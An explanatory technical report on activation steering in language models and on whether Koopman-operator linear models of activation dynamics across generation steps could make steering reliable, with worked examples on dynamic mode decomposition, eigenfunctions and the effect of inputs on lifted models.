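# Linear models of activation dynamics across generation steps, and whether they make steering reliable

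## What is being modelled when a language model writes, and what is a steering vector?

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while it generates text. A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes each new word from them. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to those activations. The method needs no retraining and relatively little data, and researchers have used it to shift sentiment, truthfulness and the tendency to refuse requests. However, the same vector can have the intended effect on one prompt and no effect on another.

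One line of research treats a language model's activations as a system that changes over time. If a simple rule, ideally a linear one, predicted how activations change as the text grows, it might also predict the effect of a steering vector several words later. Koopman theory, a branch of the mathematics of dynamical systems, offers a way to build linear rules for nonlinear systems. Whether this approach suits a language model depends first on which quantities change and what rule governs the change.

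### One sentence, one token at a time

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model often used as a reference, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) works through a much smaller example, in which the prompt is "The dog chased" and the only candidates for the next token are "cat", "ball" and "car".

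A lookup table first replaces each prompt token with a vector, 768 numbers long in GPT-2-small, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The results pass through a stack of layers, twelve in GPT-2-small. Each layer computes a correction and adds it to the vector, so the vector keeps its 768 entries from bottom to top. This running vector is the token's residual stream, and its value at a given layer is the token's activation there. Write $h_{\ell,t}$ for the activation of token $t$ after layer $\ell$. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Krishnamurthy, Zhang and Snow (2026), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI*, give the update as

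$$\tilde h_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell-1,t} + \mathrm{Attention}_\ell(h_{\ell-1,1},\dots,h_{\ell-1,t}), \qquad h_{\ell,t} = \tilde h_{\ell,t} + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(\tilde h_{\ell,t}).$$

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that processes each token's vector separately. Attention is the only part that moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes a query, a key and a value by matrix multiplication. The inner product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The output is the average of the values using these weights. For example, a large weight on "dog" at "chased" would carry over information about who is chasing. Attention is causal, meaning that each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. It is also nonlinear, because the activations determine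 both the weights and the values being averaged.

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the activation of the newest token, "chased", into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. In Krishnamurthy's example they are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". The softmax then gives each token $i$, with logit $z_i$, the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}},$$

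where the temperature $\tau$ is a setting that the user chooses. At $\tau = 1$ the probabilities are 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099, and the software draws the next token at random in those proportions. A temperature of 0.5 raises "cat" to 0.86, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.50. As $\tau$ approaches zero the draw turns into a fixed choice of the top-scoring token, a procedure known as greedy decoding.

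Suppose the draw gives "cat". The software appends it to the text and runs the network again, now on four tokens. Each pass is one generation step, and the steps continue until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

The second pass computes activations only for the new token, "cat". Attention is causal, so appending "cat" does not change the activations of "The", "dog" and "chased". The software stores the keys and values of these earlier tokens at every layer in the key-value cache and reuses them.

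### Two paths through the activations

The activations of a growing text form a grid, with layers along one side and tokens along the other. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) call a path through this grid vertical if it follows one token through the layers within a single generation step, and horizontal if it stays at one layer and follows the newest token from step to step. Pakniyat (2026) complains in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...* that studies applying control theory to language models routinely conflate the two.

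In GPT-2-small, the vertical path through the layers has thirteen points, counting the starting vector. Each layer has its own weights, so a different deterministic function carries each point to the next. The horizontal path across generation steps continues for as long as the text does. The same network, with the same weights, runs at every step, which is closer to what physicists and engineers usually mean by a dynamical system, although a token is drawn at random between each point and the next.

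Regularity across layers is poor evidence of regularity across tokens, and vice versa. Activations at neighbouring layers resemble each other partly because each layer adds its output to the existing activation. Neighbouring tokens are not linked by such a sum: the residual stream of "cat" starts from the lookup-table entry for "cat", whatever the activation of "chased" was. The update equation also implies that the activation of "cat" after layer 6 depends on earlier tokens' activations only up to layer 5. The layer-6 activation of "chased" can therefore affect the next token's layer-6 activation only by changing which token comes next. Its direct influence through attention begins at layer 7. A linear rule fitted from one layer-6 activation to the next may still predict well, because both depend on many of the same earlier activations, but it would mostly describe a correlation.

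### The full state of the generation loop

In control theory, the state of a system is whatever information suffices, together with the incoming input, to fix what happens next. Pakniyat proves that the key-value cache is exactly such a state. If $X_t$ is the cache after $t$ tokens and $x_{t+1}$ is the token just drawn, then

$$X_{t+1} = \varphi(X_t, x_{t+1}),$$

with the same function $\varphi$ at every step, and the next logits also follow from $X_t$ and $x_{t+1}$ alone. The full list of tokens so far would serve equally well, because the fixed weights can rebuild the cache from it.

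This state is large and grows with every token. For each token, GPT-2-small stores a key and a value at each of its twelve layers. Each key or value has 768 numbers, which makes 18,432 numbers per token. "The dog chased" takes up 55,296 numbers, and a text at the model's limit of 1,024 tokens takes up about 19 million. *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models* (2026) notes that this growth is a formal obstacle as well as a practical one, because theories of this kind usually require a state of fixed size.

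Taking the last 1,024 tokens as the state keeps it from growing. Pakniyat shows that generation is then a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the current one, with transition probabilities that never change. Each step multiplies the probabilities of all possible texts by the same matrix, so they evolve exactly linearly. An exact linear model of a language model therefore exists, but its matrix has one row for every possible text in the window, a number with more than 4,800 digits.

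Researchers who study the horizontal path usually record only the newest token's activation at one layer. Jaca and colleagues define their system on the whole window of activations and single out the newest one only for analysis. The newest activation captures only part of the information in that window. This is clearest at the bottom of the network, where "chased" in third position has the same vector after "The dog" as after "A thief", although the continuations should differ.

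In higher layers, attention has mixed in information from earlier tokens, so an activation there holds more of the history than it seems to. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely give different final-layer activations at the last token. Billions of comparisons on six models found no collisions. In principle, then, one final-layer activation identifies the entire prompt, and with it the probabilities for the next token. However, the proof assumes exact arithmetic, and coarse rounding can break the result. The paper's recovery algorithm also needs the activations at every position, and efficient recovery from the last one alone is left to future work. A rule that used this result to predict the next activation from the current one would have to decode a whole text from 768 numbers, which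 would be very hard to do with a single matrix. Even a perfect decoder could not predict the next activation with certainty, because the next token is sampled at random and the same activation can lead to "cat" or to "ball".

### Computing and adding a steering vector

The commonest recipe for a steering vector starts from pairs of texts that differ in the behaviour of interest. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, uses multiple-choice questions. One of them offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. Appending the impatient answer gives a positive example of short-sightedness, and appending the patient answer gives a negative one. Braun records the activation at the answer token in both cases, at layer 13 of Meta's 32-layer Llama 2-7B-Chat, and repeats this for 250 questions. The steering vector is the mean difference over the $N$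 pairs:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right).$$

During generation, the software replaces the activation $h$ at that layer with

$$h' = h + c\,v,$$

where the number $c$ sets the strength, and a negative $c$ pushes against the behaviour. Braun applies the same addition at every generation step.

Suppose each activation has only three numbers and there are two pairs of examples. The first pair's activations are (3, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), so their difference is (2, 1, 0). The second pair's are (2, 2, 1) and (0, 3, 1), so their difference is (2, −1, 0). The mean difference is v = (2, 0, 0), which keeps the first component because both pairs agree on it, while the opposite values in the second component cancel. Steering with c = 1.5 adds (3, 0, 0), so an activation of (0.5, 1, −1) becomes (3.5, 1, −1).

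Steering adds the same vector for every input, but its effect on the rest of the network varies. Before each attention and MLP computation, the model rescales the activation, discarding its length but keeping its direction. This is one of the steps that the update equation above leaves out. A steering vector of length 10, at right angles to the activation, turns an activation of length 100 by about 6 degrees and one of length 20 by about 27 degrees.

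Adding a steering vector at one step also affects later steps. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) describes how later tokens draw on the altered activations through attention, and how any tokens changed by the steering become part of the context for everything that follows.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Steering of this kind rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, gave it a formal statement, with one version tied to reading concepts from activations and another to changing them. The two come apart. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, treat them as logically distinct claims that much of the literature has run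 together:

- **Reading.** For some fixed vector $w$ and number $b$, the quantity $w \cdot h + b$ predicts, to within a stated error, whether or how strongly the concept is present in the text.
- **Changing.** Altering $h$ along the concept's direction alters the model's output as a change in the concept itself would.

Being able to read a concept from a direction in the activations does not establish that changing the activations along that direction will change the model's output, because later layers may never use that information. Testing either claim also requires specifying the model, layer, concept and set of texts. The choice of concept can make a large difference. Lee and colleagues recount that, in a model trained on the board game Othello, linear readouts of the activations told black stones from white with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but reached 99 per cent when the categories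 were "my stone" and "your stone".

Not all concepts are directions (some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for instance), and steering doesn't require them to be. According to *From Weights to Activations* (2026), it needs places in the network where adding a vector has predictable effects on behaviour, and approximate linearity may be enough to provide them. The idea that concepts are directions and this requirement for steering both concern an activation at one layer and one token. Both could hold at every step of a text even if no linear rule described how activations change from one step to the next.

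### What reliable steering would require

A reliable steering vector would have its intended effect on nearly every input. The size of the effect would be predictable from the strength $c$, and the effect would last until the text ends without making the writing worse. Existing vectors often fail the first condition, and each condition needs a separate measurement.

Braun measures the effect of steering at a single answer token. The effect size is how much steering changes the logit difference, which is the logit of the answer that matches the behaviour minus the logit of the answer that does not. Braun uses effect sizes to calculate the share of inputs that steering pushes the wrong way and the slope of the average response as $c$ runs from −1.5 to 1.5. Logits are a better measure than probabilities here because a vector can have a perfectly regular effect on the logits and still look erratic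 in the text. Suppose steering adds 1.0 to the logit of "ball" and leaves the others unchanged. After "The dog chased", the probability of "ball" rises from 0.24 to 0.47. If the logit of "cat" had started at 6.0 instead of 2.0, the same change would raise the probability of "ball" only from 0.007 to 0.018, and a reader would probably notice nothing.

Measurements at one answer token cannot show whether a steering effect lasts over several hundred tokens or what side effects it has. High steering strengths make text less fluent, so a larger effect at the first token may come with worse text later. Zhu and Zhu therefore judge a steering method by both how well it controls the target behaviour and how much of the model's general capability it preserves.

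## How can a nonlinear system be given a linear model?

The rule that produces a language model's next activations is nonlinear. In Koopman theory, such a system is modelled through a list of measurements of its state. If the list is suitable, the measurements can evolve linearly even though the state does not. Small systems with known rules and no outside inputs or randomness show most clearly how this works and where it fails.

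### Following measurements instead of states

Suppose a system has state $x_t$ at step $t$, and a fixed rule $F$ gives the next state, $x_{t+1} = F(x_t)$. An observable is any function $g$ that assigns a number to each state, such as the first coordinate of $x$ or the square of that coordinate. The Koopman operator $\mathcal{K}$ turns an observable into a new one, whose value now equals the old one's value a step later:

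$$(\mathcal{K}g)(x) = g(F(x)).$$

For any observables $g$ and $h$ and any numbers $a$ and $b$,

$$\begin{aligned}(\mathcal{K}(ag + bh))(x) &= a\,g(F(x)) + b\,h(F(x)) \\ &= a\,(\mathcal{K}g)(x) + b\,(\mathcal{K}h)(x),\end{aligned}$$

so the operator is linear whatever $F$ is. If $F$ squares a number, for example, $\mathcal{K}$ turns $x$ into $x^2$ and $x^3$ into $x^6$, and it turns $x + x^3$ into $x^2 + x^6$. The price is size. The state in this example is a single number, but the operator acts on the space of all observables, which has infinitely many dimensions.

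Koopman (1931) introduced the operator for frictionless mechanics in *Hamiltonian Systems and Transformations in Hilbert Space*. Barandes (2025) quotes the original conditions in *The History of Hilbert-Space Formulations of Classical Physics*. The motion must be reversible and must preserve a positive integral over the space of states, much as the flow of an incompressible fluid preserves volume. The observables must be measurable, and both their absolute value and its square must have finite integrals. Under these conditions the operator preserves the overall size of every observable, so no observable decays. The definition itself requires much less, and Mezić, Cortés and colleagues (2026) assume only a continuous rule and measurable observables in *Koopman operator theory*, a tutorial on the modern theory.

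Some observables evolve in an especially simple way. An eigenfunction is a nonzero observable $\varphi$ for which $\mathcal{K}\varphi = \lambda\varphi$, where the number $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. Applying the rule $t$ times then gives

$$\varphi(x_t) = \lambda^t \varphi(x_0).$$

A quantity with a positive eigenvalue below 1 decays steadily. Khan and Dey (2026), in *Certifying Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems via Koopman Spectral Analysis*, express the decay as a half-life of $\ln 2/(-\ln|\lambda|)$ steps, which is 6.6 steps for an eigenvalue of 0.9 and 69 for 0.99. If the eigenvalue is 1, the quantity stays constant, and if it is above 1, the quantity grows. A negative eigenvalue flips the quantity's sign at every step. A complex eigenvalue $\lambda = re^{i\theta}$ describes an oscillation that takes $2\pi/\theta$ steps per cycle and whose amplitude is multiplied by $r$ at each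 step. With $r = 0.95$ and $\theta = \pi/6$, a cycle takes 12 steps, and the amplitude falls to 54 per cent of its starting value over that cycle.

If an observable is a combination of eigenfunctions, $g = \sum_i c_i\varphi_i$, its whole future follows:

$$g(x_t) = \sum_i c_i\,\lambda_i^t\,\varphi_i(x_0).$$

When $g$ collects several measurements, each $c_i$ is a vector called a Koopman mode. Mezić and colleagues trace this decomposition to Mezić's 2005 work on measure-preserving dynamics on an attractor, the set of states that a system's motion settles onto. The sum can have infinitely many terms, and chaotic systems need a further term that cannot be written as a sum over eigenfunctions.

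### An exact linear model of a nonlinear system

Take a state with two coordinates and the rule

$$x_1 \to 0.9\,x_1, \qquad x_2 \to 0.5\,x_2 + x_1^2.$$

The only nonlinear term is $x_1^2$. Its own next value is $(0.9\,x_1)^2 = 0.81\,x_1^2$, a fixed multiple of its current value. Recording $x_1^2$ as a third coordinate therefore gives a system that is exactly linear:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x_1 \\ x_2 \\ x_1^2 \end{pmatrix}_{t+1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.81 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_1 \\ x_2 \\ x_1^2 \end{pmatrix}_t.$$

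This step is called lifting. From the starting state (1, 0), $x_2$ rises to 1, then 1.31, then 1.3111, before falling, and the lifted model reproduces all these values. Ordinary linearisation, which drops the squared term near the fixed point at (0, 0), predicts that $x_2$ stays at 0.

Two eigenfunctions can be read off the matrix: $x_1$ with eigenvalue 0.9, and $x_1^2$ with eigenvalue 0.81. For the third, try $\varphi = x_2 - b\,x_1^2$. One step later its value is

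$$0.5\,x_2 + x_1^2 - 0.81\,b\,x_1^2,$$

and for an eigenvalue of 0.5 this must equal $0.5\,x_2 - 0.5\,b\,x_1^2$. Matching the coefficients of $x_1^2$ gives $1 - 0.81b = -0.5b$, so $b = 1/0.31 \approx 3.226$. The eigenfunction is $x_2 - 3.226\,x_1^2$. Starting from (1, 0), it takes the values −3.226, −1.613 and −0.806, halving each time. Solving for $x_2$ gives a formula for any step:

$$x_2(t) = 0.5^t\left(x_2(0) - 3.226\,x_1(0)^2\right) + 3.226 \cdot 0.81^t\,x_1(0)^2.$$

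The first term soon becomes negligible, and the state then approaches zero along the curve $x_2 = 3.226\,x_1^2$. *Koopman invariant subspaces and finite linear representations of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Brunton, Brunton and colleagues, 2015) works through nearly the same system. In that version the coefficient of $x_1^2$ would be 0.31 instead of 1, which makes the curve $x_2 = x_1^2$.

The example works because the three observables form a closed set, meaning the next value of each is a linear combination of their current values. The set is no longer closed if the first rule is changed slightly to $x_1 \to 0.9\,x_1 - 0.1\,x_1^2$, because the next value of $x_1^2$ is then $0.81\,x_1^2 - 0.18\,x_1^3 + 0.01\,x_1^4$. The list would have to include $x_1^3$ and $x_1^4$, whose next values contain powers up to $x_1^8$, and so on without end.

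### Fitting a linear model to data

When the system's rule is unknown, the matrix has to be estimated from recorded data. Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD), which began in fluid dynamics, does this using the raw measurements as its only observables. The modeller collects snapshot pairs, each a state and the state one step later, and puts the earlier states in the columns of a matrix $X$ and the later ones in the columns of $Y$. Least squares then finds the matrix $A$ that makes $AX$ as close as possible to $Y$, and the eigenvalues of $A$ estimate the system's decay rates and frequencies.

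Applied to the first three pairs of the trajectory from (1, 0), DMD gives

$$x_1 \to 0.9\,x_1, \qquad x_2 \to 1.005\,x_1 + 0.389\,x_2.$$

The first line is correct. The second replaces $x_1^2$ with a multiple of $x_1$, which is a fair approximation while $x_1$ is between 0.8 and 1. The resulting eigenvalue of 0.389 corresponds to the observable $x_2 - 1.967\,x_1$, which is not an eigenfunction of the system.

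Extended DMD adds nonlinear observables. Williams, Kevrekidis and Rowley (2014), in *A Data-Driven Approximation of the Koopman Operator*, introduced it as a method that needs snapshot pairs and a list of observables, the dictionary, but no equations. It has four steps:

1. Collect pairs $(x^{(j)}, y^{(j)})$, where $y^{(j)}$ is the state one step after $x^{(j)}$.
2. Choose a dictionary $\psi_1, \dots, \psi_n$ and evaluate it at every state. This gives a matrix $\Psi_X$ for the earlier states and $\Psi_Y$ for the later ones, with one row per observable and one column per pair.
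3. Find the matrix $K$ that minimises the sum of squared entries of $\Psi_Y - K\Psi_X$.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of $K$. Each left eigenvector $w$ supplies the coefficients of an approximate eigenfunction, $w_1\psi_1 + \dots + w_n\psi_n$.

With the dictionary $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1^2$, the same three pairs are enough to recover the exact matrix of the worked example.

A larger dictionary can give a worse model. Mezić and colleagues illustrate this with a system similar to the one above, in which $x_1$ is again multiplied by 0.9 at each step, while $x_2$ follows a rule containing $\sin x_2$, $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$. The observables 1, $x_1$ and $x_1^2$ form a closed set, but they leave out $x_2$. With $x_2$ added, the worst relative error in predicting any combination of the observables is 4.8 per cent. Adding $x_2^2$ as well raises it to 82.3 per cent, because the next value of $x_2^2$ involves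 many products that the dictionary lacks. A useful dictionary has to be nearly closed and contain what the modeller wants to predict.

Past measurements can stand in for parts of the state that nobody measures. Suppose an experimenter sees only $x_2$ in the worked example. One value of $x_2$ does not determine the next, but two successive values do:

$$x_2(t+2) = 1.31\,x_2(t+1) - 0.405\,x_2(t).$$

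This holds because $x_2$ is a sum of multiples of $0.81^t$ and $0.5^t$. The two coefficients in the recurrence come from the sum and product of 0.81 and 0.5. Stacking the two latest values of $x_2$ into one vector, called delay coordinates, gives an exact linear model with eigenvalues 0.81 and 0.5, even though the model doesn't include $x_1$. In a language model, the newest activation at one layer captures only part of the state, so one could similarly stack several recent activations.

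High-dimensional states make handmade dictionaries impractical. An activation in GPT-2-small has 768 coordinates, which give 295,296 squares and pairwise products. A matrix acting on these and the original coordinates would have about 88 billion entries. *A Kernel-Based Approach to Data-Driven Koopman Spectral Analysis* (2014) reformulates extended DMD so that the size of the computation depends on the number of snapshots rather than the size of the dictionary.

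Another option is to learn the dictionary. In a Koopman autoencoder, a neural network called the encoder computes the observables, a matrix advances them by one step, and a second network, the decoder, converts them back into a state. If the networks are trained only to predict the observables, the encoder can eliminate the error by outputting zero for every state. Sakata, Miyauchi and Kawahara (*Understanding Latent-Dimension Scaling in Dynamical-System Learning through Spectral Reliability*, 2026) therefore also train the networks to reconstruct the original state. Even with reconstruction, learned models of this kind are often unstable or collapse onto a few dominant modes, and adding more observables does not necessarily help, according to Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (*Information Shapes Koopman Representation*, 2025).

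### Discarding spurious eigenvalues

An $n$-by-$n$ matrix always has $n$ eigenvalues, counting repeats, whether or not the system has matching eigenfunctions. Mezić and colleagues fitted a dictionary of 600 functions to the Duffing oscillator, a model of a damped mass that comes to rest at one of two positions. Only 75 of the 600 eigenvalues were larger than 0.01. The researchers judge that a comparatively small fraction of such estimates are meaningful. Enlarging the dictionary may not fix this, because some estimates converge to values unrelated to the system.

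A residual check compares each candidate with the definition of an eigenfunction. For a candidate eigenvalue $\lambda$ and observable $g$, Sakata and colleagues compute

$$\mathrm{res}(\lambda, g) = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_j \left|g(y^{(j)}) - \lambda\,g(x^{(j)})\right|^2}{\sum_j \left|g(x^{(j)})\right|^2}}.$$

A true eigenfunction has zero residual on noise-free data, and the modeller discards candidates with residuals above a chosen limit. The formula uses the actual later states, so it exposes errors that arise when the true next value of $g$ lies outside the dictionary.

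The residual can still depend on the data used to compute it. The false eigenvalue 0.389 from the DMD example has a residual of only 0.01 on the three state pairs used to fit it, but 0.71 on the first three pairs of the trajectory from (−1, 0). The eigenvalue 0.5, with eigenfunction $x_2 - 3.226\,x_1^2$, has a residual of zero on both sets.

### Testing a fitted model

For the one-step error, the model receives the true current state at every step and predicts only the next one. For the free-running error, it receives the true state once and then works from its own predictions. Suppose each one-step error is at most $\varepsilon$ and the model's matrix stretches any difference between two states by at most a factor $L$. The free-running error after $t$ steps is then at most

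$$\varepsilon\left(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{t-1}\right).$$

With $L = 0.9$ this never exceeds $10\varepsilon$. With $L = 1.1$ the bound reaches about $1{,}164\varepsilon$ after 50 steps.

The DMD model above predicts $x_2$ to within 1.3 per cent on each of its three training pairs. But when it runs freely from (1, 0), it gives $x_2 = 0.239$ after 20 steps, about five times the true value of 0.048. Similarly, when Mezić and colleagues fitted the Duffing oscillator with three dictionaries, polynomials up to degree four had the lowest average one-step error but predicted poorly over longer stretches, probably because the higher powers were far from closed.

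Long predictions also become less accurate because an approximate matrix does not keep the observables consistent with one another. After several steps, the coordinate for $x_1^2$ may no longer be the square of the coordinate for $x_1$. One remedy is to recompute all the observables from the predicted state every few steps. The run is still free-running, since the recomputation uses no true states, but the whole procedure is no longer linear.

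The training objective also affects free-running error. Sakata and colleagues tested two versions of the same autoencoder on six chaotic systems, one trained to minimise the one-step error of the observables and the other to minimise the residuals of its candidate eigenfunctions. The version trained on residuals had the lower median free-running error on every system and at every dictionary size. Its error fell steadily as the dictionary grew in four of the six systems, compared with one for the version trained on one-step error.

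A good score on the training data may not show that the model predicts well. If there are fewer snapshot pairs than coordinates and the earlier states are linearly independent, least squares fits every pair exactly, even if the later states are randomly shuffled. This would happen with one 500-token text recorded as activations with 768 coordinates. The test data should therefore consist of whole trajectories left out of the fit, since neighbouring states on one trajectory are often nearly identical. These trajectories should also cover different starting conditions. The DMD model was fitted only to positive values of $x_1$, and from (−1, 0) it predicts that $x_2$ will become −1.005, when the true value is +1.

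Finally, the model has to predict better than the guess that nothing changes. In a slowly changing system, this guess can score well on standard measures. If a signal has constant mean and variance, and its successive values have a correlation of 0.99, repeating the last value accounts for 98 per cent of the variance. On the third training pair, where $x_2$ moves only from 1.31 to 1.3111, the guess is more than ten times as accurate as the DMD model. For a fair comparison, both must use the same information, so in a free-running test, where the model receives only the starting state, the guess repeats that state at every step. The comparison is especially important for neighbouring layers of a language model, because their activations are already similar.

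### Limits on exact finite models

The Koopman operator exists for every system described here, but there may be no finite matrix that reproduces it exactly. As Sakata and colleagues note, the only finite closed set may be the one containing just the constant function, which has the same value for every state and so is useless for prediction. In *Canonical forms for polynomial systems with balanced super-linearizations*, Belabbas (2022) described whether a useful finite set exists as an open problem.

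A nonlinear system with several isolated fixed points can have an exact finite linear model that includes the state's own coordinates. *Koopman Embedding and Super-Linearization Counterexamples with Isolated Equilibria* (Arathoon and Kvalheim, 2023) proves that such smooth systems exist in every dimension above one, for any finite number of isolated fixed points. Brunton and colleagues had argued that no system with more than one fixed point could have such a model, because a finite linear system has only one, and many later papers repeated the claim. But a linear system can also have a whole line or plane of fixed points, and the lifted states can meet it at just a few isolated places.

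Liu, Ozay and Sontag (2023), in *Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets*, established conditions under which the obstruction is real. Their theorem concerns limit sets, the sets that trajectories approach in the long run, which may be fixed points, cycles or chaotic attractors. It applies to systems in continuous time, on a path-connected region that trajectories never leave, under two conditions:

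- Every trajectory is precompact in the region. Roughly, it stays bounded and does not run towards a missing edge.
- The region contains more than one limit set, but at most countably many.

No continuous, one-to-one lifting to a finite-dimensional linear system then exists, because any continuous lifting must send all the limit sets to the same set. In a linear system, the starting points that lead to any one limit set form a closed set. If the lifted limit sets differed, these closed sets would divide a path-connected region into countably many separate pieces, which is impossible. The theorem does not apply to Arathoon and Kvalheim's two-dimensional counterexample because some of its trajectories are not precompact.

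The equation $\dot{x} = x - x^3$, which has fixed points at $x = -1$, $0$ and $1$, shows what goes wrong. Away from $x = 0$, the observable $y = x^{-2} - 1$ obeys the linear equation $\dot{y} = -2y$. But $y$ is 0 at both $x = -1$ and $x = 1$, so those two fixed points look the same in the linear model, and $y$ becomes infinite at $x = 0$.

An exact model may still exist on part of the region. Liu and colleagues give a system in the plane whose trajectories spiral onto a circle of radius 1 from everywhere except the origin. With the origin removed, only one limit set remains, and three observables are enough for an exact linear model: $x_1/r$, $x_2/r$ and $1/r^2 - 1$, where $r$ is the distance from the origin. The first two rotate at constant speed, the third decays exponentially, and together they determine the state. Another option is to allow discontinuous observables. For the Duffing oscillator,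 one such function equals 1 at starting points that lead to one resting position and 0 at all others. It jumps at the boundary between these two sets, but it never changes along a trajectory, so it is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1.

The theorem also constrains learned observables. Liu and colleagues prove that, under the same conditions, a continuous dictionary that separates two limit sets cannot fit the data perfectly once the sampling interval is short enough and the samples cover the region densely enough. Models with some error are still possible. The theorem does not apply directly to a language model, which generates text in discrete steps.

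Chaotic systems often lack the eigenfunctions. Their Koopman operators can have a continuous spectrum, which adds an integral over a range of values to the decomposition instead of a sum of separate modes. In a 1932 passage that Barandes translates, von Neumann suggested that a purely continuous spectrum was the general case for classical mechanical systems confined to a finite volume.

A simple chaotic rule shows the consequence for a fitted model. The rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part. The observable $\cos(2\pi x)$ becomes $\cos(4\pi x)$, then $\cos(8\pi x)$, $\cos(16\pi x)$ and so on, never returning to an earlier wave. Among observables with a finite mean square, only the constants are eigenfunctions. Extended DMD, with the first three waves as its dictionary and plenty of evenly spread data, still produces a matrix whose three eigenvalues are all zero. The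 fourth wave is uncorrelated with the first three, so least squares approximates it by zero, and the model predicts that every wave becomes zero within three steps. In the real system each wave keeps its full amplitude for ever, and the residual of the zero eigenvalue is 1, an error of 100 per cent.

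## What happens to a lifted linear model when something pushes on the system?

The linear models described so far apply to undisturbed systems. A steering vector disturbs the system by shifting an activation to a value that the language model would not have produced by itself. Control theorists call such an outside influence an input. A lifted model can predict undisturbed behaviour perfectly and still mispredict the response to a push, partly because of the data used to fit it and partly because a push moves the lifted coordinates nonlinearly.

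### Why undisturbed data are not enough

Recordings of an undisturbed system cover only the states it reaches on its own. In the worked example, the rule multiplies $x_1$ by 0.9 and replaces $x_2$ with $0.5\,x_2 + x_1^2$, and trajectories soon settle close to the curve $x_2 = 3.226\,x_1^2$. On that curve, each step multiplies $x_2$ by 0.81. A modeller with only late recordings could therefore fit the rule $x_2 \to 0.81\,x_2$ and find almost no error, even on new trajectories.

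A push on $x_1$ reveals the mistake because it changes $x_1^2$ but not $x_2$, so the state leaves the curve. The true rule changes $x_2$ one step later, while the fitted rule predicts no change. The undisturbed data could not have distinguished the two rules, because they agree on every state the system reaches without a push.

The same problem can arise with activations. If a linear model is fitted only to activations from ordinary text, and these hardly vary along the steering vector, the fit contains almost no information about what happens when steering moves them in that direction.

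The remedy is to push the system while recording it. In *Linear predictors for nonlinear dynamical systems*, Korda and Mezić (2016) apply random pushes and record each state, the push and the next state. They then use least squares to estimate the effect of the push and the system's own motion together.

### One push with opposite effects

Let $u$ be a push added to $x_1$ in the worked example:

$$x_1 \to 0.9\,x_1 + u, \qquad x_2 \to 0.5\,x_2 + x_1^2.$$

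The next value of the lifted coordinate $x_1^2$ is now

$$(0.9\,x_1 + u)^2 = 0.81\,x_1^2 + 1.8\,x_1 u + u^2.$$

The undisturbed model contains only $0.81\,x_1^2$. The other two terms are the effect of the push, and $1.8\,x_1 u$ depends on the state.

Suppose $u = 0.5$ for one step and zero afterwards. Nothing happens to $x_2$ at first, because its next value depends on the old $x_1$. Two steps after the starting state, the push has changed $x_2$ by

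$$1.8\,x_1 u + u^2 = 0.9\,x_1 + 0.25.$$

This is +1.15 if $x_1$ started at 1, and −0.65 if it started at −1. The same push therefore raises $x_2$ in the first case and lowers it in the second, and the effect changes sign at $x_1 \approx -0.28$. Watching $x_2$ before the push would not show which case applies, because without a push it takes exactly the same values from (1, 0) as from (−1, 0), as the two states have the same $x_1^2$.

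A modeller might keep the matrix for the undisturbed system and add 0.5 to the first coordinate. The lifted model then predicts no change in $x_2$, because $x_2$ depends on the third coordinate, which the modeller has left unchanged. After this change, the third coordinate is no longer the square of the first.

After the push ends, the undisturbed model is exact again. If the change in $x_2$ after two steps is $D$, it becomes $1.31D$ and then $1.3111D$ before fading. The effects from the two starting states therefore keep their opposite signs.

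A push that continues at every step, as in Braun's steering experiments, behaves differently. Starting from (−1, 0), a constant push of 0.5 makes $x_2$ lower than it would have been without the push, by 0.65 after two steps, 0.96 after three and 0.62 after four. After five steps $x_2$ is 0.39 higher, because the push has by then carried $x_1$ past zero. The effect stays positive from then on, so measuring after two, three or four steps would give the wrong sign for the long-run effect.

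### Three ways to include a push

Let $z_t$ be the lifted state, $A$ the matrix of the undisturbed model and $u_t$ the push, which may have several components $u_{i,t}$. Three forms are common:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{linear input:} \quad & z_{t+1} = A z_t + B u_t \\
\text{bilinear:} \quad & z_{t+1} = A z_t + B u_t + \textstyle\sum_i u_{i,t} N_i z_t \\
\text{state-dependent input:} \quad & z_{t+1} = A z_t + B(z_t, u_t)\,u_t
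\end{aligned}$$

With linear input, the matrix $B$ is constant, so a given push adds the same amount to the lifted state whatever state the system is in. After $k$ steps, the effect of a single push is $A^{k-1}Bu$, which does not depend on the state. The model is easy to fit, and standard methods of linear control apply to it directly.

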